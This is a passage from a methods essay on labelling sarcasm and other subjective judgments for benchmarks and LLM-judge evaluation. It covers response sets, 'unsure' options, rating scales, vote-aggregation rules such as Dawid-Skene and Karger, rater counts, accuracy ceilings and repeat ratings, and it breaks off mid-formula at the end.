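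A designer can estimate β by asking some readers both kinds of question about the same items. According to the project's code repository, about 100 such paired ratings are enough to reconstruct the response sets with reasonable accuracy, so an existing dataset can still be used. Without paired ratings, the designer should report performance as a range. Guerdan and colleagues had already proposed such intervals in their 2024 framework.

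The two-step account assumes that everyone who accepts both labels for an item is equally likely to choose a given one. This probably wasn't true of the three Yorùbá annotators, who had different thresholds. The earlier version also allows for mistakes by separating the labels a reader would consistently endorse on careful reading from the ones the reader marks, but it assumes that all readers have the same error rates.

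### What happened when researchers chose judges both ways

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The earlier version, which used eight models, describes the procedure in more detail. The tasks included natural language inference, the fluency of summaries and toxicity, but not sarcasm. Each model answered every question ten times in both formats, which showed how it broke ties. On fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models, so the two values in the worked example are realistic for language models.

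It is less clear whether they are realistic for people. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets by assuming values of β from the range they had measured in the models. They then tested how closely each chosen judge matched people's decisions about which outputs to block, and how accurately it estimated how common a property was. In both tests, an item counted as positive if enough raters would include the positive label in their response sets, which gave measures based on response sets an advantage from the start. Forced-choice agreement is still the more direct measure for a developer who wants to predict a forced majority vote.

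The 31% is thus the largest loss under assumed human behavior, and smaller losses were common. In the earlier version's results, the best measure based on forced answers did nearly as well as response sets until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Some losses were large even when the researchers assumed that people's forced answers fully reflected their views. For fluency, one forced-choice measure favored GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 0.28. Both models are old, but any two raters that break ties differently can produce the same kind of error.

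A newer study, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), is more reassuring about the design of LLM judges in general, because most design changes made little difference. It combined ten recent models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, giving 120 judges each for sentiment and toxicity. On average, the judges' mean ratings differed from the human mean ratings by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

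Toxicity, the more subjective of the two, was more sensitive to the scale. Changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Without that scale, toxicity judges differed by only 0.07 points on average.

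Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test response sets, so their result does not settle the problem of tie-breaking. Their reassuring figure is also an average over about 500 sentences for each quality, so ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. On individual sentences, 83% of the toxicity judges were off by more than half a point on average. The ranking of models also depended on the design. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but ninth in two others.

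In a separate task, the judges marked answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Two judges that differed only in the underlying model gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all items but on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones. Part of this gap arises because Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined "ambiguous" by disagreement among the judges. Still, a sarcasm test with many disputed remarks resembles those 47 items more than the other 553. Designers can conclude from this study that prompt wording rarely distorts an average seriously, but not that the choice between forced answers and response sets is harmless.

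### Telling annotators how to break the tie

The simplest repair keeps two labels and adds an instruction to answer "sarcastic" whenever that label is reasonable. This makes f equal to 1 for people and models alike. In the worked example, both would then answer "yes" 70% of the time, and the forced answers would directly give the share who accept "yes". Adding a clearly defined "maybe" for remarks that fit both labels is even better, since the answers would then be 30% yes, 30% no and 40% maybe. The earlier version of the paper recommends one of these repairs wherever possible, and response sets otherwise.

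An instruction can also settle where the category begins. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this the prescriptive approach. Annotators put their own opinions aside and apply one belief set out in the guidelines. The descriptive approach encourages annotators to give their own views, as in an opinion survey. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should choose one approach deliberately, because otherwise their data will reflect neither a range of opinion nor a consistent standard.

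They demonstrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 to label 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
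|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made a very large difference, while the short definition had no effect. The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, so its members apparently relied on their own views. A sarcasm dataset whose annotators receive only a dictionary definition is therefore probably descriptive in practice, whatever its builders intended.

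High agreement under a rule shows that annotators apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good account of hate speech, since annotators can also apply a bad rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues accept this and see an advantage in having the rule in writing, where others can read and challenge it. A company that moderates posts under its own policy needs data labelled under a written rule. The drawback is that the rules fill a long document and still leave gaps. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. The descriptive approach needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to give a representative picture of opinion, and a disagreement may turn out to be a mistake rather than a difference of opinion.

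For sarcasm, a rule helps most when the problem is a vague definition. Guidelines could count a rhetorical question as sarcastic whenever its literal answer is obviously no, which would leave annotators less to argue about in the creationist reply. They could also specify how much evidence the Yorùbá annotators should require. But annotators cannot tell from any definition whether the writer of "Wow, they are such a great community" meant it. A rule can only supply a default, such as "not sarcastic" unless the text contains a cue. Annotators would then agree on the label, but a model would get the item right by applying the default, without understanding the remark any better.

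### Whether "unsure" invites laziness

Adding "unsure" to a form is easier than writing guidelines, but survey researchers have long distrusted the equivalent option in opinion polls. They worry about satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable answer to avoid the effort of finding a better one. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. Respondents with the lowest cognitive skills, as measured by education, were the most attracted to a "no opinion" option. Offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, and many polling organisations stopped offering it. Annotators who earn a fixed sum per remark have an even more obvious reason to satisfice, because they earn more per hour by working faster.

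The evidence came from in-person and telephone interviews around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, revisited the question online with 4,810 American adults. They asked each person whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and let a randomly chosen group also answer "don't know". The researchers expected people without an opinion to guess if they didn't have that option, which would pull the result toward an even split.

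The same arithmetic applies to sarcasm. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers understand a remark and 48 of them call it sarcastic, while the other 40 don't recognise the person it mentions. If those 40 guess, about 20 will say "sarcastic". The overall share will then be 68%, compared with 80% among the readers who understood the remark, which makes it look more disputed than it is.

In the experiment, more people declined to answer when they were offered a "don't know" option, especially those who knew little about politics. Those who still answered were more confident than people who weren't offered the option. Offering it changed overall support on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It changed the differences between groups of respondents more, mainly on issues that get little public attention. So leaving out the option does little harm where nearly everyone has a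 view. Leaving it out matters more for remarks about obscure footballers or old court cases, and for comparisons between groups of readers who know different amounts about them.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, argue that offering "unsure" does not encourage satisficing (choosing an easy answer to save effort) and gives useful information about difficult items. They showed 480 people images of digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of annotators expressed doubt at least once about an ordinary handwritten digit, compared with 42% for an image that a program had generated to be ambiguous.

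Annotators did not click "unsure" at random, but this doesn't rule out satisficing, because people who choose "unsure" to avoid effort should also do so more often when an item is hard. Elkjær and Wlezien make the same point about surveys, which is why they also asked how sure people were of their answers. An annotation project could ask this too, or include a few clear-cut remarks and check who marks them "unsure". Pavlovic and colleagues used three easy digits as attention checks and excluded anyone who failed one.

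A more basic problem is that "unsure" can mean several things. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior*, an article on survey methods, lists five reasons other than ignorance for choosing "don't know": mixed feelings when the form has no middle category, a neutral view when it has no neutral answer, not understanding the question, uncertainty about what the points on the scale mean, and satisficing (settling for an easy answer to save effort). For example, "unsure" could come from a reader who sees that a remark works as both praise and scorn, or from one who has never heard of its target.

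The form used for *GEB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about recognising abstract patterns in images, stories and mathematical statements, let reviewers choose among four separate answers: a single label, several plausible labels, no suitable label, or insufficient evidence. Reviewers rarely included the intended label among several. When that label was hidden from them, they chose it alone in 86.1% of judgments and either alone or with others in 87.0%. However, they could see models' predictions as they worked, which may have encouraged them to choose a single label. The same four options would suit sarcasm well, although "no suitable label" would mostly apply to spam and unintelligible text.

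### Collecting response sets in practice

A response set can record that both labels fit, whereas "unsure" leaves this unclear. It is better to collect the set by asking about each option separately, which makes people consider every one. Pavlovic and colleagues point to survey research in which respondents told to select all that apply from a list tended to tick the first plausible option and give the rest little thought. A sarcasm form could ask whether "sarcastic" is a reasonable label for the remark and then whether "not sarcastic" is. Two yeses would mean that both labels fit, and two noes would suggest a misunderstanding.

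Giving a response set takes an extra click, but perhaps not much extra thought. According to the project's repository, response sets may reduce the effort when there are only two or three options, because annotators don't have to choose between equally good answers. They may increase it when there are many options, but there has been little research on either point. The repository also reports that hasty and somewhat inaccurate response sets still rank judges correctly, because the human errors affect the comparison for every judge alike. Such sets would be less suitable for measuring how good any one judge is.

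Annotators will also differ in what they consider "reasonable". One may accept both labels for half the remarks, and another for hardly any. Response sets therefore still depend on personal thresholds, and a designer should still check how often each annotator accepts both labels before treating the totals as a property of the remarks.

### Scales, and the cost of cutting them in two

Categorical answers also don't record how strongly a reader favors one interpretation. A reader who strongly favors a sarcastic reading but can imagine a sincere one gives the same answer as a reader who is evenly torn. A graded scale, such as the 1-to-6 ratings of replies to Steve, can record this difference.

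But people use scales differently. Suppose one annotator rates three remarks 2, 4 and 6, and another rates them 1, 3 and 4. They agree on the order, but with a cutoff at 3.5, the first annotator counts as calling two remarks sarcastic and the second only one. Pavlovic and colleagues cite studies in which yes-or-no questions gave more reliable ratings than graded scales and were better at detecting subtle flaws. They also decided against asking for percentages, because people are poor at expressing their confidence as numbers.

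Like "unsure", a middle score is ambiguous. An annotator may give it to a remark that is definitely but only mildly sarcastic, or to one that could be either bitterly sarcastic or entirely sincere. To distinguish these cases, a designer needs a separate question about how certain the annotator is.

Researchers often collect graded ratings and then cut them into two classes for scoring, which throws away much of what the scale recorded. With a cutoff at 3.5, average ratings of 3.4 and 3.6 get opposite labels, while 3.6 and 6.0 get the same one. The statistical cost is easy to calculate if the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution. Let r be the correlation between a model's score and the human ratings, and let p be the share of remarks above the cutoff. After the cut, the correlation becomes

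r × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where z is the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. For an original correlation of 0.50, the results are:

| Share labelled sarcastic | Correlation after the cut | Items needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.6 times as many |
| 31% | 0.38 | 1.7 times as many |
| 10% | 0.29 | 2.9 times as many |

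The last column is an approximation that works best for weak correlations. The 31% row matches the share of replies to Steve that their writers rated as at least somewhat sarcastic. If a designer splits those ratings into two labels at that point, a test with 1,000 replies has about as much power to detect a weak relationship between a model's scores and people's as a test with 580 replies that keeps the original ratings.

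Sometimes ratings must be reduced to a binary label, as when a moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up. Even then, the test designer can publish the original ratings and apply the cutoff only at the end, so that people with different policies can choose their own cutoffs.

### Measuring remarks and annotators together

Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, offers a way to keep a graded result and correct for strict and lenient annotators. In a school test, it places pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on a single scale. For sarcasm, it would do the same with the sarcasm in a remark and the strictness of an annotator. In its simplest form, if P is the chance that an annotator answers "sarcastic", then

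ln(P / (1 − P)) = level of sarcasm in the remark − strictness of the annotator.

Suppose a remark has a level of 0.5. An annotator with a strictness of 0 will call it sarcastic 62% of the time, and one with a strictness of 1.5 will 27% of the time. Fitting the model to many annotators' answers gives an estimate of each remark's level and each annotator's strictness. A "no" from someone who says "no" to almost everything then counts for less than a "no" from a lenient annotator. This works only if annotators label some of the same remarks, because otherwise a strict annotator looks the same as one who happened to get sincere remarks.

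The most lenient and the strictest Yorùbá annotators, with rates of 46% and 31%, differ in strictness by at least about 0.6. If the lenient annotator would call a text sarcastic half the time, the strict one would do so at most about 35% of the time.

In 2020, Kennedy, Bacon, Sahn and von Vacano broke hate speech into parts and asked annotators graded questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanising and whether it called for violence. They combined the answers into one continuous score, adjusting for how severely each annotator judged. A similar form for sarcasm might ask separately how far the intended meaning departs from the literal one, how obvious the writer made that difference, and how much contempt the remark expresses. Annotators would then not have to decide whether the remark counts as sarcastic.

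The adjustment assumes that annotators would put the remarks in the same order if they were equally strict. That is plausible for the Yorùbá annotators, who said they looked for the same signs. The assumption fails for "William is such a Cheesehead!", which Dutch and American readers may understand differently. Treating a Dutch reader who sees a slur as just stricter would remove a real difference in meaning. Model-fit checks can reveal that something is wrong with such an item, but the designer would learn more by asking each group for its response sets and keeping their answers separate.

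## Combining several judgments into one reference label

Few builders of sarcasm datasets adjust for how strict each annotator is. Most collect a handful of yes-or-no answers per remark and use a voting rule to reduce them to a single category, called a hard label. Some also publish the share of annotators who chose each category. The choice of voting rule can change which remarks count as sarcastic and which of two models looks better.

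### Rules that count votes

The simplest rule requires a fixed number of votes for a label. The creationist reply first got its "sarcastic" label under a rule that required two votes out of five to seven, on the theory that some people notice sarcasm that others miss. A majority rule treats the two labels alike. It always gives an answer when the number of annotators is odd, but an even number can produce ties, which designers often break at random.

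Some dataset builders require more than a majority. *Sarc7* (2025), which sorts sarcastic lines from television into seven types such as "deadpan" and "brooding", required at least three of four annotators to agree on the type. *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022) describes its rule as majority voting, but it also moved eight of 264 new videos to the non-sarcastic class because at least one annotator had dissented, so a single annotator could overrule the majority. *MuSaG* (2025), a German dataset with video and sound, has two versions, one containing only the statements that all annotators labelled the same way.

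MUStARD, the set of television dialogues, used a third annotator to break ties. *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019) describes how two graduate students labelled 5,884 utterances from *The Big Bang Theory*. Both students called 98% of the utterances non-sarcastic, but their kappa was only 0.15 because they seldom chose the same utterances as sarcastic. They discussed 20 of the videos and labelled the set again, which raised kappa to 0.23. A third annotator then watched the disputed videos and decided each one. For 624 videos from other sources, the students' kappa was 0.59, and a third annotator again settled the differences.

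When a label is this rare, a kappa of 0.23 means that the students agreed on only about one in seven of the utterances that either of them called sarcastic. The third annotator alone decided the rest. This amounts to a majority vote of three with fewer annotations, except that the third annotator knows that every video is disputed.

In the end, 345 of the 6,365 videos were labelled sarcastic. To balance the classes, Castro and colleagues drew 345 non-sarcastic videos at random, giving priority to those that more people had annotated. If only disputed videos went to a third annotator, this priority favoured non-sarcastic videos that one of the students had called sarcastic. The non-sarcastic half of MUStARD may therefore contain many borderline remarks and be harder to classify than users might assume.

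### Whose standard a majority applies

The Yorùbá dataset is an example of voting among annotators who mostly agree, as its high kappa indicates. Of its 436 texts, the most lenient of the three annotators marked 200 as sarcastic, the middle one 179 and the strictest 135.

The published totals for each annotator and each pair show that in 67 of the 73 split votes, either the lenient annotator alone answered "sarcastic" or the strict annotator alone answered "not sarcastic". Three people who rank the texts in the same order but set different thresholds for sarcasm would produce this pattern. The lenient and middle annotators disagreed on 27 texts, and the lenient annotator marked 21 more texts as sarcastic than the middle one did, so the lenient annotator must have answered "sarcastic" in 24 of the 27 disagreements. Jimoh and colleagues incorrectly report an almost even split of 14 to 13 and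 conclude that these disagreements were essentially random.

The majority label therefore matches the middle annotator's answer on 432 of the 436 texts, so majority voting in effect applied one person's threshold. Disputed texts ended up under both labels because a text was labeled "sarcastic" when only the strict annotator dissented and "not sarcastic" when only the lenient one did.

A different voting rule would have adopted a different person's threshold. Suppose that three models each copy one annotator perfectly. These are the numbers of texts that each rule labels sarcastic, and the models' accuracy against those labels:

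| Votes needed for "sarcastic" | Sarcastic texts | Lenient model | Middle model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 203 to 205 | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| Two of three | 177 to 181 | 95% | 99% | 89% |
| All three | 130 to 132 | 84% | 89% | 99% |

(The totals allow a small range of counts, but the rounded percentages are the same across that range.) The strict model scores 15 points lower than the lenient one when one vote is enough and 15 points higher when all three are needed, even though the annotators' and models' answers are the same in both cases.

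### Weighting the raters

Counting votes gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Several methods try to correct this by estimating how reliable each rater is. One method scores each vote as +1 for "sarcastic" or −1 for "not sarcastic", multiplies it by the rater's average kappa with the other raters, and adds up the results.

Karger's algorithm, published in 2011, estimates the reliability of raters and the labels of items together. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm scores each item by adding up the weighted votes. It then raises a rater's weight for each vote that has the same sign as the score from the other raters, and lowers it for each vote with the opposite sign. It repeats both steps until the weights settle. A rater who is consistently wrong ends up with a negative weight, so their "no" counts as evidence for "yes". The method has trouble when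 raters label very different numbers of items. In their data, Swanson and colleagues found that its reliability estimates tended to reflect how many items a rater had labeled rather than how reliable the rater was.

Dawid and Skene's method, from 1979, estimates two error rates for each rater: how often the rater misses sarcasm and how often the rater sees sarcasm that is not there. Suppose that one rater is right about 90% of both sarcastic and sincere remarks, while two others are right about 60%. The first answers "sarcastic" and the others "not sarcastic". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of sarcasm are

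(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4,

or a probability of 80%. A majority vote would have given the opposite label. Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, the method guesses the labels, calculates the error rates from them, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats.

Separate error rates can correct for an annotator's strictness. The strict Yorùbá annotator called at most two texts sarcastic when no other annotator did, so a "sarcastic" from this annotator is strong evidence that the others would agree, while a "not sarcastic" is weaker evidence.

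But these methods assume that each item has one true label, and they score raters by how well they agree with the rest. If a few Dutch readers regularly see slurs where many American readers see nicknames, the calculation treats the Dutch readers as prone to false alarms and gives their labels less weight. Chew and colleagues include Dawid and Skene's model among those that treat stable differences between people as error. In their alternative account, each person may have a different true label, and these differences are part of what the dataset should record. Higher agreement after selecting raters is also weak evidence that the labels are better. Jang and Frassinelli report that in one part of Sarcasm Corpus V2, agreement was 80% among all nine annotators and 89% among the best three, but an increase was almost guaranteed if "best" meant those who agreed most with the others.

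### Six hundred replies with 25 raters each

Swanson and colleagues compared the rules on the same sarcasm data. They started with 10,003 replies from online debates, each with five to seven votes, and scored them using Karger's method. They then chose 100 replies that scored as clearly sarcastic, 100 that scored as clearly not sarcastic and 400 near the border, 300 of which leaned slightly towards sarcasm. They collected 25 new votes for each of these 600 replies. Raters saw ten replies at a time, including two from each clear-cut group, and were told that some, all or none might be sarcastic. They could answer only yes or no. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.387.

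On an earlier dataset drawn from the same debates, the two-vote rule and Karger's method gave very different results:

| Two-vote rule | Karger: sarcastic | Karger: ambiguous | Karger: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic (1,406 replies) | 172 | 109 | 1,125 |
| Not sarcastic (1,403 replies) | 8 | 47 | 1,348 |

Of the 1,406 replies that the two-vote rule labeled sarcastic, 1,125 (80%) were not sarcastic under Karger's method, mainly because two votes out of six or seven are a minority. Two careless votes can also be enough to get a sincere reply labeled sarcastic. If each of six raters has a 15% chance of calling a sincere reply sarcastic, it will get at least two such votes 22% of the time.

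The two-vote rule was not necessarily wrong about all 1,125. Both methods used the same few votes, and the 25 new votes sometimes supported the original minority. In one reply, a user mocked gun bans after a student had killed a burglar with a samurai sword. Two of the first five raters called it sarcastic, as did essentially all of the 25 new ones. Of the study's 262 replies from the earlier dataset, 78 originally had exactly two sarcastic votes. After the new votes, Karger's method labelled 44 of those 78 sarcastic. Across all 262, the two-vote rule matched the later labels 192 times, while a three-vote rule would have matched them 182 times. The 262 came largely from borderline replies leaning towards sarcasm, so these proportions would not hold for the whole dataset. Swanson and colleagues leave open whether the two-vote rule helped or hurt their earlier results.

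The more elaborate methods showed no clear advantage over a majority vote. On the 200 clear-cut replies, accuracy was 82.5% with a few raters and rose by about five points with 15 to 20. However, the "correct" labels for those replies came from applying Karger's method to the earlier votes, so this test could not show whether any method was better at finding sarcasm.

The methods can still disagree about a close vote. The reply to the complaint about activists, "And this is a bad thing?", got 13 of 25 votes for sarcastic. A majority rule labels it sarcastic, but Dawid and Skene's method, which weights the votes, gives it only a 19% probability of being sarcastic.

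### What seven raters can settle

Swanson and colleagues conclude that about seven raters are enough and that fewer than ten of the 600 replies remain ambiguous. To estimate how many raters are needed, they counted the replies whose label after 23 votes differed from their label after the first few. The label differed for 37 replies after three votes, 17 after seven and ten after 15. Another of their results suggests that more labels change, since three-rater labels matched the 25-rater labels for only about 80% of the 400 borderline replies, leaving about 80 mismatches.

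Either way, they were measuring whether the majority had stopped changing. They called a reply ambiguous if the four methods together gave it no clear label. All four use the same votes, so they can easily agree on a reply that split the raters 15 to 10. A majority can be stable even when 40% of raters disagree with it.

Seven votes also often fail to find the majority view when opinion is close. If a share p of all readers hold the more common view, the chance that a vote of n randomly chosen readers (with n odd) picks the less common one is

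Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to (n − 1) / 2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k readers from n. This gives:

| Readers who hold the more common view | 3 raters | 5 raters | 7 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |

When 80% of readers agree, a majority vote of seven raters nearly always matches the majority view. When 60% agree, seven raters pick the minority view 29% of the time, and it takes about 65 raters to reduce that risk to 5%. At 52%, even 25 raters pick the majority view only slightly more often than chance. In the experiment, few labels changed after the first seven votes, partly because of the clear-cut replies and partly because the 23 votes included those seven. A second group of raters would have overturned more labels.

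Whether to spend money on more raters or more remarks is a separate decision. Extra votes make the label more dependable without reducing disagreement among readers.

### The best possible match with individual readers

Disagreement among readers limits how well any model can match an individual reader's judgment. If a share p of readers call a remark sarcastic, a model that answers "sarcastic" matches a randomly chosen reader with probability p, and one that answers "not sarcastic" matches with probability 1 − p. The best answer therefore matches with probability max(p, 1 − p). The average of this value over all remarks is the highest expected accuracy against individual readers for any model that gives one answer per remark.

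Suppose a test has 100 remarks. Readers split 95 to 5 on 50 of them, 80 to 20 on 30, and 55 to 45 on the last 20. The ceiling is

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 82.5%.

A model that always chooses the majority label scores 100% against the gold labels but only 82.5% against individual readers. Two other models can each get 90 of the 100 gold labels right and still differ in how often they agree with individual readers. A model whose ten errors are all on remarks that split readers 55 to 45 agrees with them 81.5% of the time, while one whose ten errors are all on remarks with a 95 to 5 split agrees with them 73.5% of the time.

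Agreement between readers is below this ceiling. Two randomly chosen readers both answer "sarcastic" with probability p² and both answer "not sarcastic" with probability (1 − p)², so in the example they agree on 76% of remarks. A model that gives the more common answer to each remark can therefore match readers better than they match each other, even without any special insight into sarcasm.

Alpha can be used to roughly estimate the ceiling for a real dataset. When about half of all votes are "sarcastic", the ceiling lies between (1 + α) / 2, if some remarks split readers evenly and all others are unanimous, and (1 + √α) / 2, if every remark is equally disputed. The 600 replies have an alpha of 0.387, so their ceiling is between 69% and 81%, assuming balanced votes. A model with 90% accuracy against the gold labels of such a test would be good at predicting the majority, but even a perfect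 majority predictor would disagree with at least 19% of individual judgments.

Small groups of raters make the ceiling look too high. With three raters, the larger side always has at least two-thirds of the votes, so a remark that splits readers equally appears to have a ceiling of 75% on average. The Yorùbá votes give a ceiling of 94%, which is accurate for those three annotators but probably too high for Yorùbá speakers in general.

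### Separating mistakes from real differences

These ceilings count every dissenting vote, including careless ones. A designer can't tell from the votes alone how much of the dissent is error.

Some of that evidence came from the second round of VariErr NLI, in which annotators reviewed their own and each other's explanations. The 500 items had 878 labels, counting each different label once per item, and the self-review classed 129 of them (15%) as errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a peer test, which kept an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. After the peer test, alpha was 0.69 and the items had 1.28 labels on average, compared with 0.50 and 1.5 after the self-review.

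Peer review gives higher agreement partly because it is another majority vote, which can remove a minority reading that its author still defends. It can also keep a mistake, as when two of the other annotators accepted the explanation that a price of 5 or 6 cents contradicts "as much as $5", although the annotator who wrote it withdrew it. Self-review is therefore the better test of error, if people are willing to admit mistakes.

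That willingness seems to vary. When Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026, they estimated that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation more self-critical would reject about 21%, and one who was one standard deviation less self-critical would reject about 2%. The estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, but it means that the number of errors depends partly on who is reviewing.

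The reanalysis also found that voting against the majority is a poor sign of error. Annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus on ambiguous items as on other items. This result is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. But the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on the ambiguous items. Together, these results suggest that much of the disagreement came from readings annotators were prepared to defend. The disagreement could also come from a shared shortcut or a difference in expertise, as Chew and colleagues point out, so consistency does not prove that a reading is reasonable.

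Another approach is to ask about the parts of a judgment separately. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) did this for sentences that give a reason to buy something, taken from commercial documents. Experts had divided the reasons into three categories and written three yes-or-no criteria for each category. Five language models applied the nine criteria to 4,699 sentences. Some criteria had unclear boundaries. For example, when at least one model found a "mandatory requirement", the models split three to two 38% of the time, compared with 23% for "perceived quality".

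A separate problem was that 45% of the sentences that met any criterion met criteria from more than one category, so annotators could agree about everything in a sentence and still choose different labels. To check this, five human experts assigned categories to a sample of sentences. They split most often between performance and user experience (37.5% of cases), the pair that also overlapped most in the models' answers.

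Unclear criteria need better definitions, while overlapping categories need a priority rule or permission to choose both. A designer could use separate questions about sarcasm, like those suggested earlier, in the same way. If readers of the creationist reply agreed that its closing question was insincere but split over the scorn, the designer would know that the definition was the problem. Rair and colleagues tested only one task and relied mainly on language models, which may share tendencies that people don't have. Their method also shows where votes split, but not whether the wording is vague or readers legitimately differ.

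### Repeat ratings and corrected toxicity scores

Asking the same person twice is a more direct way to detect unstable answers. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeat ratings to estimate how well toxicity detectors matched individual people. They define a person's primary label for an item as the one that person would give most often if asked many times. If an answer differs from the primary label with probability q, two answers from the same person will differ with probability r = 2q(1 − q). Solving for q gives

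q = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

They applied this method to 1.8 million online comments with four to ten annotators each, and just over 100,000 repeat ratings. In one group of disputed comments, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a q of 0.18. With two labels, the corrected share of people who consider a comment toxic is (p − q) / (1 − 2q), where p is the observed share. If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%. The correction attributes some of the dissent to noise, but about a third of people still have "not toxic" as their primary label.

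Gordon and colleagues then compared a detector's predictions with these estimated individual labels instead of one gold label per comment. They did the same for a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority answer and so scores 1.0 on every measure against ordinary gold labels. One measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives a ROC AUC of 0.5.

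| Detector and labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector, one gold label per comment | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real detector, corrected individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Majority oracle, corrected individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The detector's score fell from nearly perfect to mediocre even though its output didn't change. Language models have since overtaken small networks like this detector, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. The oracle's scores depend only on people's answers, so a better model would not raise them.

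Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC or recall. A detector that ranked comments by the share of people who consider them toxic could exceed the oracle's ROC AUC of 0.734, because the oracle treats a share of 55% the same as one of 100%. Accuracy is easier to compare across tasks. The oracle's corrected accuracy was 99.7% for choosing the right sense of a word and 91.1% for recognising objects in small photographs, but only 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles on a three-point scale.

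The correction is imperfect. Gordon and colleagues checked their estimates on 577 comments for which some annotators had answered at least three times, comparing them with the answers those annotators gave most often. The correction removed only 27% of the error in accuracy and 36% of the error in ROC AUC. Repeat ratings also don't reveal consistent mistakes, since someone who misunderstands the instructions may give the same wrong answer every time. And a changed answer is not always a mistake, because a reader who finds both labels reasonable may choose a different one each time.

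Later work has kept the idea of comparing models with individuals. In the 2025 competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised, one of the two tasks was to predict each annotator's answer to each item. But comparing a model with one answer per person still gives it no credit for another label that the person would have accepted. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, and repeat ratings cannot remove it, because people still have to pick one label each time.

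## Letting the model answer "neutral"

Even a comparison with individual readers usually assumes that the model gives one of two labels. The usual prompt requires this, so, like a yes-or-no form for readers, it leaves no record of doubt. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models with an instruction to output "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic" and nothing else. *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of text that mixes Hindi and English, used almost the same wording.

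### What each answer format can express

The simplest change is to add a third label such as "neutral". Unless the prompt defines it, the word could mean that both readings hold, that the model cannot classify the remark, or that the remark has no particular tone.

A designer can also keep the two labels and ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 1. But a score of 0.5 next to "sarcastic" doesn't show why the model is unsure. There may be good grounds for both readings, or the model may know nothing about the person the remark mentions.

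Repeated sampling has the same limitation. The designer asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and records the share of each answer. A five-to-five split could come from an ambiguous remark or a poorly informed model. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that common measures of uncertainty, even in combination, do not separate these two causes. Ten identical answers do not prove that an item is clear either, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement between models exposed some confident errors that one model's uncertainty score missed.

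With access to a model's probabilities, a designer can compare the label words before the model prints either one. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, calculate

s = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

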